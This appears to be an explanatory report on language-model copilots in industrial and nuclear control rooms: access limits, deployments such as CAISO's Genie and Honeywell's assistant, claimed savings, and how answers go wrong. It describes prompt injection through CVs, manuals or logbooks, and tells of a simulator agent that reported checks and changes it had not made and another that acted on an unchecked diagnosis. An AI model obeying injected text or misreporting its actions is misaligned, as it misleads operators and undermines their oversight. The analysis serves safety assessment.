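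Crews' peer checks and independent verification can also catch wrong advice, but they work less well if both people consult the same copilot. Du and colleagues similarly point out that several software agents repeating a claim from one logbook entry do not corroborate it. Two operators who both ask about pump B will both get the limit from revision 6, and their agreement will make the wrong number look more reliable. For the check to be independent, the second operator would have to open the controlled document or read the instrument directly.

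Read-only access limits how fast damage can spread. An agent with write access could repeat an error on 20 pumps before anyone noticed. An operator following bad advice usually acts on one piece of equipment at a time and can see how it responds. The restriction therefore protects well against a runaway sequence of commands, but much less well against a single wrong but plausible answer.

### Hostile text, leaks and outages

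Some wrong answers may result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will later read. In David C's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. In a plant, the instructions could be in a supplier's manual, a maintenance request or a logbook entry. Developers can lower the risk by marking retrieved text as data and training the model to give it less authority. David C doubts that they can ever eliminate the risk, and he warns against products that claim to. He recommends assuming that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, then using ordinary software to restrict those tools.

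An attacker gains relatively little by controlling a read-only copilot's answers. They can't open a valve, but they can mislead the crew and perhaps extract anything the copilot can read. Simple tampering may be harder to detect than injected instructions. If someone changes a trip limit in a document from 9 to 11, the page contains no instruction to detect, and the copilot will quote the wrong limit with a correct citation. The best protection is to control who can add or edit documents. Mermer and colleagues would admit only sources that are already part of the experiment's official operations, and would have experts tag each document and set how long it remains valid. Those sources include selected logbook entries as well as approved procedures, so the entries need to be chosen carefully.

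A diode stops commands from entering the plant, but it does not prevent leaks, because its purpose is to let data out. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years, and even temperatures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is producing. The risk of a leak depends heavily on where the model runs. The assistant at the Advanced Light Source can use a model on a computer inside the control-room network, or send requests through a laboratory gateway to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The outside models may be more capable, but using them sends the prompt, and any plant data in it, off site. Mermer and colleagues chose an isolated network with no internet connection, so their staff would have to install and maintain the whole model locally. They also plan to remove passwords, computer names and unneeded configuration details from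 the documents before the model sees them.

The copilot may also stop working after the crew has come to depend on it. If the model runs off site, a storm that disrupts the grid could cut the operators' connection to it just as alarms start to multiply. Hosting the model locally avoids that failure, but the local computer can still break down. Operators who have relied on the copilot to find every alarm response sheet may then be slow to find one themselves. This habit could develop even if the copilot were perfectly accurate. Crews can limit the risk by keeping the ordinary document system within reach and practising with the copilot switched off.

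### How reading turns into acting

Projects often start with read-only access and plan to add control later. Du and colleagues recommend that agents at their own facility first read, then propose changes for review, and only later carry out selected procedures. Three systems show how the safety argument changes as agents gain more access.

Mermer and colleagues propose an assistant, ALICE-FIT, for operators of the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) at CERN. FIT is a detector that signals to the larger ALICE experiment when particles have collided, and ALICE can't collect physics data without it. Operators watch FIT around the clock and have to combine alarms, logbooks and written instructions when something fails. In the pilot, the assistant would read measurements, alarm histories and documents, and suggest what to do, but it would have no function for carrying out control actions.

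This is read-only by permission. The network path exists, because the assistant would sit on the detector's control network and exchange messages with the control system in both directions. It has to send messages to show its warnings on the operators' screens. The arrangement is reasonable, but unlike a diode, it relies on correct configuration, and it makes the next stage easy to add.

That stage consists of "Quick Commands", buttons that run pre-approved procedures such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command, give its reasons and show a preview of the low-level operations. An operator with the right role would then have to confirm it. Before the command ran, a separate program would check the equipment's state and block the command if, for example, the beam was in an unexpected condition.

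Previously the operator had to find the procedure and work through it, which gave several chances to notice that it was the wrong one. With a Quick Command, the operator would only have to read a preview and click, so a mistake by the copilot could reach the equipment more easily. The program's checks would stop a reset at a dangerous moment, but they would allow an unnecessary reset of healthy boards in safe conditions. A fixed, tested command also prevents typing errors, so for routine resets it could well be safer than working by hand. Mermer and colleagues have published a design, but no results that show whether it is safer.

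The Accelerator Assistant has gone further and run an experiment on a real machine, the Advanced Light Source, where its normal mode in the control room is read-only analysis. In a demonstration, Hellert and colleagues asked it to measure the beam size while moving magnets called insertion devices through their range and back. The assistant found the right signals, retrieved three days of past settings and wrote a program to run the experiment. After approval, the program stepped each device through 30 positions in each direction and took five measurements at each position. Preparation took a few minutes, where an expert would have needed several hours, but the measurement still took about an hour.

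The operator's approval had to cover more here than it would at CERN. A Quick Command is a known procedure that staff have tested in advance, while the Accelerator Assistant's program was new. Reviewing it means reading unfamiliar code and working out what it will do to the machine. One approval then allows dozens of changes, a few seconds apart. The operator can stop the program but can hardly check each step, so safety depends more on limits outside the model. The control system keeps its usual constraints, and the person who wrote the request sensibly confined each device to positions it had used in the previous three days. A less careful request might not have included that limit.

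Human approval is also a setting. The Advanced Light Source has configured its assistant to require approval for every write to the control system. However, the underlying software, Osprey, lets users change the approval settings with a short typed command while it is running, and it supports fully automatic operation (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). This flexibility is convenient for a laboratory with many kinds of task, but it also means that someone could change the approval requirement on a busy night.

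The Advanced Photon Source also uses Osprey, and Du and colleagues describe tighter limits there. Most of the work is read-only. Where an agent may write, a program checks the request against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. In one case, the agent runs an existing measurement routine from start to finish instead of writing its own scanning program. This is less flexible, but staff have already tested the code that moves the magnets. Martin reports in *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley’s X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* that other American accelerators are adopting Osprey and that Hellert has begun working with engineers at ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. Nvidia, whose chips run the assistant's local models, published the article.

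*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025), from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, describes a language-model agent that carries out commands, but only in a training simulator of a small reactor. The agent uses functions that read and change the simulator's variables. In ten heat-up runs, it was about 7% faster than a person on average and more consistent. When it followed a written procedure for changing power, it asked for confirmation before each step.

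In another test, the researchers simulated a break in a steam line and told the agent to diagnose the reactor and start a cool-down if it expected a shutdown. It identified the fault and began cooling without asking again. The reactor still shut down, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the simulator's limitations. A person had approved the cool-down rule in advance, but nobody checked the diagnosis before the agent acted.

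This removes the time for a person to check, which is the second half of the safety argument. The diagnosis came from a separate neural network that recognised a healthy reactor 98.42% of the time, so it would report a fault in about one of every 63 healthy cases. With a read-only copilot, that would be a false alarm for the operator to investigate. As this test was set up, the agent could start cooling down a healthy reactor. A later paper, *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025), also had the agent write a new procedure modelled on an existing one. An operator who approves each step of such a procedure no longer has an approved document to compare it with.

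The agent also sometimes reported checking a variable or changing a value when it had done neither. It carried out the step when the researchers told it to again, but they first had to notice the omission. Operators who make every change themselves know what they have done to the plant, but when an agent makes the changes, they have to confirm each one on the instruments because the agent's report may be false.

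## Where are copilots in use, and what do they save?

Most copilots on the market work less directly with the equipment than the experimental agents at accelerators and in reactor simulators. They read maintenance requests, regulations and reports of past events, and many of their users work in offices rather than at control panels. Vendors nearly always promise to save time, but almost all the published figures come from vendors or their customers, and few show how much working time users saved.

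### Planned outages in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the power system for about 80% of California and part of Nevada, uses a copilot to review outages. An outage is a period when a line, transformer or generator is out of service, usually for planned maintenance, and customers normally don't notice it. CAISO still has to check every outage request, because an unexpected failure is more dangerous while another line is down for repairs. The outage details also feed into market calculations and reliability studies, so a mistake can affect those too. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the project, was written by two of its employees, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan.

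CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States through its RC West service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that RC West handles more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing them takes analysts roughly 40 hours for each day of outages. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which supplies the copilot. His article describes a 2026 conference panel at which he and Gopinathan both spoke.

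When the project began, grid managers started on the next day's list at about 6 p.m. GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California’s Electric Grid* describes them searching the reports for keywords and calculating how losing each line or transformer would affect supply. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur says in Slashdot's *California Set To Become First US State To Manage Power Outages*, a repost of part of an MIT Technology Review article, that reading one report may take less than a minute. But there may be 200 or 300 reports, and each department searches them for its own keywords. At a full minute each, 300 reports would take one department five hours.

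OATI's copilot, Genie, divides this work among several programs, which the company calls agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes three of them. The first scans each request, including the free-text notes, for terms in CAISO's dictionary of operational keywords and flags possible discrepancies. The second looks for past outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures. The third compiles a nightly report for the reviewers.

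Staff can also ask Genie questions in a chat window, such as which maintenance requests could limit Path 66 tomorrow. Path 66 is the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link that engineers call COI. Khuhro points out that a general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance. Genie searches CAISO's records and procedures and cites specific documents in its answers.

Khuhro reports that Genie is now in use and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Looking up a procedure or a network diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. Genie also gives operators a new map of spare generating capacity for each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply with demand in its area.

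The eight minutes is the computer's running time, less than a second per request. How much of their 40 hours the analysts save depends on what they still read. If Genie flags 50 of 500 requests and a reviewer spends four minutes on each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Skimming the other 450 for a minute each would add seven and a half hours. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from not reading the requests Genie leaves unflagged, which is safe only if Genie rarely misses a problem.

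Khuhro gives no figure for missed problems, although someone at the panel asked how to test for them. The speakers recommended comparing the copilot with older methods, validating it separately for each use and each balancing authority, and keeping people in the loop as a second check. People can catch missed problems only if they also look at what the copilot did not flag.

CAISO's statements are more cautious than OATI's. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote during the prototype stage, when the tool still had to meet its performance targets, and they list aims but no results. Latitude Media reported that CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time in July 2025. The first measure of success would be the total time staff spend reviewing outages, but CAISO had not yet established how long the work took without Genie. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which announced an OATI-sponsored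 conference session in February 2026, still described Genie as under development.

According to the May 2026 slides in CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), RC West was "testing a new AI tool" to monitor next-day capacity across its region. The slides do not name the tool, but it sounds like the capacity map that Khuhro says is live. CAISO may have finished testing it by the time of the panel, or different parts of Genie may have gone live at different times. Neither the slides nor Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give a before-and-after figure for review time, so OATI's account is the only source for the savings.

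Khuhro describes the setting as a live control room, but most of his results concern preparation for the next day. The capacity map and an agent that watches critical outages and warns staff as conditions change are closer to live operation, but he reports no results for the agent. On the same panel, Vikas Singhvi of EPRI distinguished automating reports and studies from supporting decisions, and Khuhro adds that people often confuse the two and are then disappointed. Genie's nightly analysis is mostly automated report-writing.

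CAISO and OATI both say that people, not Genie, make the final decisions. Some of Genie's agents are "autonomous", meaning only that an event can start them without a request from a person. Neither organisation explains whether Genie's software permissions would stop it from changing a request in the outage system. Gopinathan told MIT Technology Review that if the analyses prove reliable, CAISO may consider automating more functions on the grid.

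### Document search at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have started by using copilots for paperwork. Technical staff at Diablo Canyon in California spent about 15,000 hours a year looking for documents, according to *Neutron, l’AI che snellisce la burocrazia nelle centrali nucleari*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. That is the working time of seven or eight people. The plant now uses Neutron, a search and question-answering tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. TecnoAndroid claims that search times have fallen drastically but doesn't say by how much.

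Neutron draws on more than 53 million pages from ADAMS, the NRC's public document database. It is an office tool, used mainly by engineers who need old records for licensing and maintenance. TecnoAndroid's example is an engineer who wants to know how a plant dealt with a particular bolt in 1985. The search relies on FERMI, a family of embedding models that Atomic Canyon developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory for nuclear vocabulary. Because FERMI handles only the search, much of the time saved at Diablo Canyon may come from better search, in which case that saving would remain if Neutron only displayed the pages.

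Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August 2026 that a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available across the North American fleet after six months of pilots. It developed NIVA with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants share reports of past events through INPO. One part of NIVA uses industry documents to answer questions and cites them. Another searches the event reports by meaning, so an engineer investigating a vibrating pump could look for similar cases at other plants.

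World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists the industry-wide documents behind the first part: NRC guides and technical reports, Nuclear Energy Institute guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. If NIVA uses only these, it lacks the trip limit for a particular pump, which is in the plant's own alarm response sheet. It could then help an engineer investigate the vibration over several days, but not tell a control-room operator whether to stop the pump now.

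It is also unclear how many control-room operators use NIVA. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says it is for "plant operators", which could mean the people at the panels or the companies that own the plants. Atomic Canyon mostly refers to "nuclear professionals". The only power company it names as a user is Constellation, which has 26 reactors in six states. Atomic Canyon presents the launch as a move to operational use at scale, but in the same announcement a Constellation executive says his company is "exploring" such tools. The announcement mentions early benefits but gives no figures for them. A third part of NIVA, for troubleshooting, is still in development, with a pilot due later in 2026.

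Nuclearn (2026), a competitor, already sells Equipment AI, a tool for diagnosing equipment. It combines measurements from the plant historian with work orders, operator logs, procedures and design documents to help engineers decide which of an ordinary day's many low-level alarms point to real faults. This is much closer to the control room's work than searching regulations, because the copilot interprets live data. Nuclearn says the product is running at several plants and has significantly improved alarm response and diagnosis times, but it names no plant and publishes no times. It also does not report how often the diagnoses were right, and a quick but wrong diagnosis could send a maintenance crew to the wrong part of a machine.

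The most specific nuclear figure comes from an engineering office, that of the small-reactor designer NuScale Power (2026). The company tried tools based on another Nuclearn product and found that they could cut the time needed to find relevant information "by as much as 80%". That is a best case from the company's own trial, and the average may have been much lower. If an engineer spends a fifth of a task looking for documents, even an 80% cut in search time shortens the whole task by only 16%.

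### Honeywell's early warnings

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is designed for control-room operators to use while a plant is running. Honeywell launched it commercially in April 2026 as an addition to Experion PKS, its control system for process plants. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it first. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that the assistant predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have occurred. The range may reflect separate averages for different sites or types of alarm. Honeywell says the assistant advises operators, who take any corrective action themselves.

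A language model is a more obvious tool for explaining an alarm than for predicting one. The simplest forecast extends a trend. If a bearing is at 76 °C and keeps warming by 0.5 °C a minute, it will reach its 80 °C alarm limit in (80 − 76) / 0.5 = 8 minutes. A forecasting model trained on the plant's history can improve on this, for instance by accounting for the faster temperature rise when oil flow is low. Its output is a number or a probability. A language model could then put the forecast into a sentence, find similar events in the records and bring up the right procedure.

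The published accounts do not clearly separate these two jobs. Automation World credits language models with analysing the data and warning operators, and Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* refers to "AI and language models" together. Honeywell may have combined them in an unusual way, but if the product works like most forecasting systems, the 5 to 10 minutes measure the forecasting model's performance. They are not evidence that the language model's explanations are correct or help operators.

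Five minutes' warning would be valuable, since it gives an operator time to open the alarm response sheet before the horn sounds. But an average warning time covers only the alarms that the system predicted. Suppose a plant has 100 alarms in a day, and a system predicts 60 of them seven minutes ahead but also gives 240 false warnings. Its average warning time is seven minutes, although it missed 40 alarms and four out of five of its warnings were false. Neither account of the pilots gives the share of alarms predicted or the number of false warnings, so the assistant could be much better than this example or just as bad.

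False warnings are hard to count because a warning that helps an operator prevent an alarm looks the same in the record as a wrong forecast. Engineers can avoid this problem by first recording the system's forecasts without showing them to anyone. Once they know how often the forecasts are right, they can turn on the display and see whether the number of alarms falls. Express Computer reports that the pilots took place in live operations and that the warnings reduced the risk of unplanned downtime, but it gives no downtime figures from before or during the pilots.

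### Time saved and accidents avoided

| Copilot | Users and place | What it reads | Can it act? | Claimed benefit and who reported it | No published figure for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | CAISO outage reviewers, mostly next-day planning | Outage requests, past outages, procedures | People decide; permissions unclear | 500+ requests in under 8 minutes; lookups in seconds (OATI, citing CAISO) | Staff hours saved, missed problems |
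| Neutron | Engineers at Diablo Canyon, office | NRC records | No control function described | Much less searching (press) | Time saved, accuracy |
| NIVA | Nuclear staff, mostly office work | Industry guidance and event reports | No control function described | Faster search (Atomic Canyon) | Time saved, accuracy, number of users |
| Equipment AI | Nuclear engineering teams | Historian data, work orders, logs, procedures | No control function described | Faster alarm response and diagnosis (Nuclearn) | Times, correct diagnoses |
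| AtomAssist | NuScale engineers, office | Engineering and licensing documents | No control function described | Up to 80% less search time (NuScale) | Average saving, accuracy |
| Experion Operations Assistant | Process-plant operators, control room | Live and past plant data | Advises only | Alarms predicted 5 to 10 minutes ahead (Honeywell) | False warnings, missed alarms, downtime |

Faster searching is the best supported of these benefits. The figures come from interested parties, but they are easy to believe because software can go through thousands of pages faster than a person can. Genie's nightly reports and the Accelerator Assistant's beam-size experiment also provide some evidence of faster preparation. However, the Assistant's developers estimated the hours of preparation saved for a single demonstration, and nobody timed an expert doing the same job.

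Shift handover and training are plausible uses, but there is less evidence for them. A copilot that summarises a shift's log entries should make handover quicker, and EPRI's experimental alarm tool already adapts its explanations for novices. Constellation hopes that such tools will help pass on knowledge. But none of these projects has published handover times or a test of whether new operators learn faster with a copilot.

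Claims of fewer upsets and safer decisions have no data behind them at all, and counting accidents would be a slow way to get any. Suppose a reactor has one unplanned shutdown a year and a copilot prevents a fifth of them. A study that wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need this many reactor-years with the copilot and the same number without:

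(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

Constellation's 26 reactors would take more than 13 years to supply each half. Simulator trials are more practical because researchers can stage the same fault for many crews.

### A fair comparison with conventional search

A copilot may beat an old document system only because the old system has a poor search function. A fair trial would compare three tools: the plant's existing system, a modern search engine that displays the approved page, and a copilot that uses the same search engine but also writes an answer. The second and third tools should have the same documents and the same filter for revisions in force, so that any difference between them is due to the language model. Neutron and NIVA would suit such a trial, since their search models could run without the generated answers.

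Genie needs a similar comparison, against an ordinary program that looks for a fixed list of keywords. That program could probably search 500 requests in much less than eight minutes. The language model could still be worth using if it understands free-text notes, where an engineer may describe a problem without using any of the listed words. OATI could measure this by counting the real problems that Genie finds and the keyword program misses.

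The trial should time each search until the user has confirmed the answer, because the copilot's initial answer may be wrong. Suppose a conventional search takes 4 minutes. If a copilot answers in 20 seconds and the user spends another 90 seconds opening the cited page and checking it, the copilot saves 130 seconds. If 5% of its answers are wrong and the user catches every error and then searches the conventional way, the average saving drops by 12 seconds to 118. A user who never opens the cited page appears to save 220 seconds. A study that measures only speed would therefore show the largest savings for the users who check least, so it also has to score whether each final answer was correct.

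The questions should come from real shift records. They should include some whose answers are not in the documents and some for which an obsolete revision gives a different number. Each operator should use all the tools, in an order that varies between operators, so that practice does not favour one tool. The trial should run for several weeks, because people may check a new tool more carefully than one they have come to trust.

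CAISO could begin without a new trial, because its archive contains old outage requests in which reviewers found mistakes. It could remove those cases from the history that Genie searches, run the original versions through both Genie and a plain keyword program, and count how many of the mistakes each one catches.

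## How, and how often, do the answers go wrong?

Most of a copilot's wrong answers occur because the search software gives the language model the wrong text or because the model misuses the right text. Anyone trying to fix a copilot has to know which happened, because a better model helps little if the search keeps finding the wrong page.

Some of the clearest examples come from Idaho National Laboratory (INL). In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) loaded 20 documents with 6,662 pages into a retrieval system. They included the technical specifications (the operating limits in a nuclear plant's licence) and the safety analysis report for the Joseph M. Farley plant in Alabama. The team asked for facts an engineer would need when applying to raise the plant's power, and compared the answers with a real application. Phi-3-small,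 a small Microsoft model from 2024, wrote the answers on a local computer.

### Errors that start in the search

Sometimes the search misses the right page. Mapes and colleagues asked their system to define MSLB ("main steam line break"), a rupture in one of the pipes that carry steam from the steam generators. The definition is on page 6.2-31 of the safety analysis report, but the search returned irrelevant text, and the language model, Phi-3-small, replied that it didn't know. That was the right reply given that text, but an ordinary text search for "MSLB" would have found the page.

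When a control-room search returns the wrong pages, the cause is often that the operator and the procedure use different words. An operator might ask how long the emergency diesel generator can run unloaded. If the procedure calls this "no-load operation" and mentions it only in a note under the monthly test, the search may instead return pages about loading the generator, which share more words with the question but don't contain the time limit.

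A page that is nearly right can do more harm than an irrelevant one. When the INL team asked for the peak design pressure of Farley's containment, the sealed building around the reactor, the system answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) instead of the correct 54. The 55 came from a generic document for plants of the same design, which gave the number in square brackets. The brackets probably meant that each plant should insert its own figure, but Phi-3-small dropped them and gave the number as Farley's. The error is small, but it makes the building look slightly stronger than it is.

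The obsolete alarm sheet for pump B causes the same kind of error, and so would a valve list for unit 2 that reaches an operator on unit 1. Labels and filters can solve this, as Huwiler and colleagues found with software manuals. But in the Farley case, filtering out the generic document would lose facts that the plant's own documents lack, which is why the team had kept it in the collection. It would be better to label the document as generic and use it only when no plant-specific page answers the question.

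The system could also answer when the search found nothing useful, even though its instructions were to reply "I don't know" if unsure and not to invent information. Mapes and colleagues asked it whether the containment spray system, which sprays water to condense steam after an accident, keeps the pressure below the design limit. The search again returned irrelevant text, but this time Phi-3-small answered yes and added an explanation from its training. The failure is easy to overlook because the answer was correct. If an operator had asked for the pressure at which the sprays start, the model could have drawn on its training and given another plant's setpoint.

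The team also asked whether the sprays raise or lower the pressure during an MSLB. Phi-3-small correctly answered that they lower it, but it expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak". The model had declined to define the abbreviation when the team asked directly. An instruction to abstain evidently has some effect, but a plant can't rely on it.

### Errors that start in the writing

Even with the right page in its prompt, the model can cite the wrong source for a fact. When the INL team repeated its question about containment pressure as a bare phrase, "Peak design pressure containment", the search found the right page this time and Phi-3-small correctly answered 54 psig. But it cited table 6.2-6, which does not contain the design pressure. The original sentence refers to that table for the calculated peak pressure in an accident, which stays below the design pressure, and Phi-3-small attached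 the reference to the wrong figure.

An operator who opened the table to check the answer would not find the design pressure there. This would waste time, and the operator might even mistake another pressure in the table for the limit. The copilot can prevent some of these errors by linking directly to the page it retrieved instead of letting the model write the reference. The link would lead to the right page, but the operator would still have to check that the page supports the whole claim.

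A summary can be wrong because of what it leaves out. Suppose a procedure for starting a cooling pump has six steps, and a warning above them limits the motor to two starts an hour. An operator whose first two attempts have failed asks the copilot how to start the pump. The copilot lists the steps correctly but omits the warning, and a third attempt overheats the motor. A model is likely to drop the warning because the operator asked for steps and the warning isn't one. The warning can also be lost if it is in a separate chunk of text that the search doesn't retrieve. The safest remedy is for ordinary software to copy every caution and precondition word for word from the procedure, so that the model can't shorten them.

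The error can also start in the operator's question. Suppose an operator asks, "Since the relief valve is shut, why is the pipe after it still hot?" when the valve is actually stuck open and steam is passing through it. The copilot may reply that the pipe holds heat from an earlier release, which would make sense if the valve were shut. A model continues the text it receives and is trained to give useful replies, so it is usually more likely to accept a question's assumption than to dispute it. The search makes this worse because it looks for the words in the question and returns passages about closed valves. A copilot with access to live data could check the valve's position before answering, if the instrument measures the valve itself and not just the signal to close it.

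Tests can easily miss this failure. For a successful baseline example in the INL study, the researchers turned a sentence from the documents into a question. The search therefore had an almost exact match, and the correct answer was yes, so a model that agreed with every question would have passed. Asking the same question with a false assumption would show whether the answer came from the document or from the question.

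### Errors with live data

Live readings bring other errors. If a data feed stops, the copilot can report old readings as current ones. The model can also misunderstand accurate, current readings, as happened in a trial at Texas A&M University. In that trial, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a test rig that imitates a small reactor. Pumps push water around the rig's loops, electric heaters replace the nuclear fuel, and a motor moves a dummy control rod.

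The rig was idle, with its water and heaters at about 26 °C. The team wanted to raise its power, and a digital twin had forecast the resulting conditions, including heater temperatures of about 90 °C. GPT-4o received the current readings and the forecast, and had to describe the present state, predict what would happen and point out any risks.

The copilot treated the forecast for after the power increase as a description of what the rig should already be doing, although nobody had turned up the power yet. It said the water was colder than expected, took this as a sign of "insufficient heat generation", and suggested that heat was not passing properly from one loop to the next. An operator who believed the reply could have looked for a fault that did not exist. The prompt had labelled the forecast values "expected", which probably contributed to the confusion. "Forecast after the power increase"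 would have been clearer.

The reply also described the temperatures in the final cooling loop as close to expected. One of them was, but the outlet was at 26.38 °C, nearly 6 °C below the forecast of 32.05 °C. Ordinary code could have calculated that difference and put it in the prompt.

Lim and colleagues judge the reply much more favourably and conclude that such models can be effective "digital advisors". They say GPT-4o advised the operator to change power in 5% steps and pause for 30 seconds after each, but the reply they print only recommends moving the control rod gradually. They also report that GPT-4o flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates, but don't say how many they tried or how many it missed. The paper documents only one scenario, and the developers assessed the result themselves, so the trial can't provide an accuracy rate. A newer model might well interpret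 the same numbers correctly. The paper prints the readings, the forecast and the question, so other researchers could run a similar test. They couldn't repeat it exactly, because the paper omits GPT-4o's standing instructions.

Diagnosis is even harder, because different faults can produce the same readings. Suppose the level reading in a tank falls while the flow in and the flow out remain equal. The tank may be leaking, or the level instrument may be failing. A model that has only these readings may diagnose a leak because incident reports describe leaks more often, even though the readings are consistent with either fault. A reading from a second level instrument would show which fault it is.

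Research on heating and ventilation gives some idea of how well language models diagnose equipment. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. In one, Zhang and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 on faults in air-handling units, the machines that condition and circulate a building's air. Its accuracy on a standard set of faults rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, and it also did well on air-handling units from other datasets. Other equipment, such as chillers, needed separate training. A copilot that diagnoses pumps well may therefore not diagnose compressors well.

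Neubauer and colleagues also cite a study by Xiao and Xu in which a system of several agents gave different recommendations on different runs. The review classifies three of its 66 studies as close to ready for industry use and none as ready. None of the 66 reports sustained use in a working building. The reviewers still think it is reasonable to try language models soon for answering operators' questions from documents, as long as a person supervises.

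### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

The invented phrase "Minor Stationary Leak (MSLB)" is formatted like a real technical term, with capital letters and a bracketed abbreviation. Engineering documents use this format constantly, so a model can reproduce it even when it fills in the wrong words. The same applies to numbers, since "The design pressure is 55 psig" reads as naturally as "The design pressure is 54 psig". Smooth wording is evidence that the training text contained many similar sentences, but it isn't evidence that the stated fact is correct.

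*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where such errors come from. A model can learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur throughout its training text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, can't be inferred from a pattern, so a model will often get them wrong if they appeared only once in training, or never. Alarm setpoints are similar because engineers choose them for particular machines, and many appear only in a plant's private documents, which the developers of a general model have probably never had.

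Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer even when they lack the fact in large part because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so developers who work towards high scores end up with models that guess.

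The paper's remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to deduct points for mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 4 = −2.75 points on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so it is worth giving. A control room needs this kind of scoring because an invented trip limit does much more harm than a reply that the copilot couldn't find one.

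Retrieval can add to the problem when it finds a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. Such a passage supplies vocabulary and numbers for a plausible answer, so it may make an unsupported reply more likely than an obviously useless passage would. Phi-3-small invented a meaning for MSLB when its prompt contained a passage about containment pressure and the spray system, but declined to define the term when the retrieved text was irrelevant. Two replies are not enough to establish a pattern, and the model also answered the earlier spray question from irrelevant text.

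### Measured accuracy on nuclear questions

The INL examples show how answers go wrong but not how often, because the researchers chose them to illustrate particular failures. The best recent evidence on error rates comes from *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026), which tested models on the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination. This exam covers reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components, and candidates for a reactor operator's licence needed 80% to pass it until the NRC discontinued it in 2022. The study used 14 exam papers from 2015 to 2021, which had 697 usable multiple-choice questions.

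Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. It runs on one workstation without a network connection, so it is a realistic choice for a plant that can't send data off site. By itself, the model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and failed every exam paper. With passages retrieved from the US Department of Energy's training handbooks, it scored between 62% and 65% but still failed every paper. The researchers then trained it further on 3,577 other NRC questions with worked explanations. This raised its score to 75.6% without retrieval and 79.8% with it, and the best version passed 8 of the 14 papers. Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

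Even these scores overstate what the model knows, because each question has four options and random guessing would get a quarter of them right. Operators don't give a copilot four options. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 51.9% would mean that it knew about (0.519 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 36% of the answers, and the best version would know about 73%. This correction is rough, since real models can often rule out one or two options. The exam also gives no credit for leaving a question blank and deducts nothing for a mistake, so it doesn't test whether the model would abstain when it should.

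The best version scored 68.4% on questions with a diagram or graph, compared with 82.5% on text alone. The two groups cover different subjects, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, control-room operators use piping diagrams in their everyday work, so the lower score is a reason for caution about answers based on them. Retrieval helped little with these questions. Before the extra training, one way of dividing up the handbooks lowered the score on image questions from 71.3% to 62.5%, while another left it unchanged. After the training, the same two methods raised the score slightly, from 65.4% to 68.4% and 69.1%. The retrieved passages contained only text, so they could not supply information from a figure.

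The best version also did poorly on the March 2015 exam for boiling-water reactors, scoring 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The untrained model scored less than 4 points below its own average, so the questions were probably not unusually hard. The training questions may have covered some of the exam's topics poorly. Hwang and colleagues warn that an operator would get no sign of such a gap, because the assistant's answers would be equally confident on well-covered and poorly covered topics.

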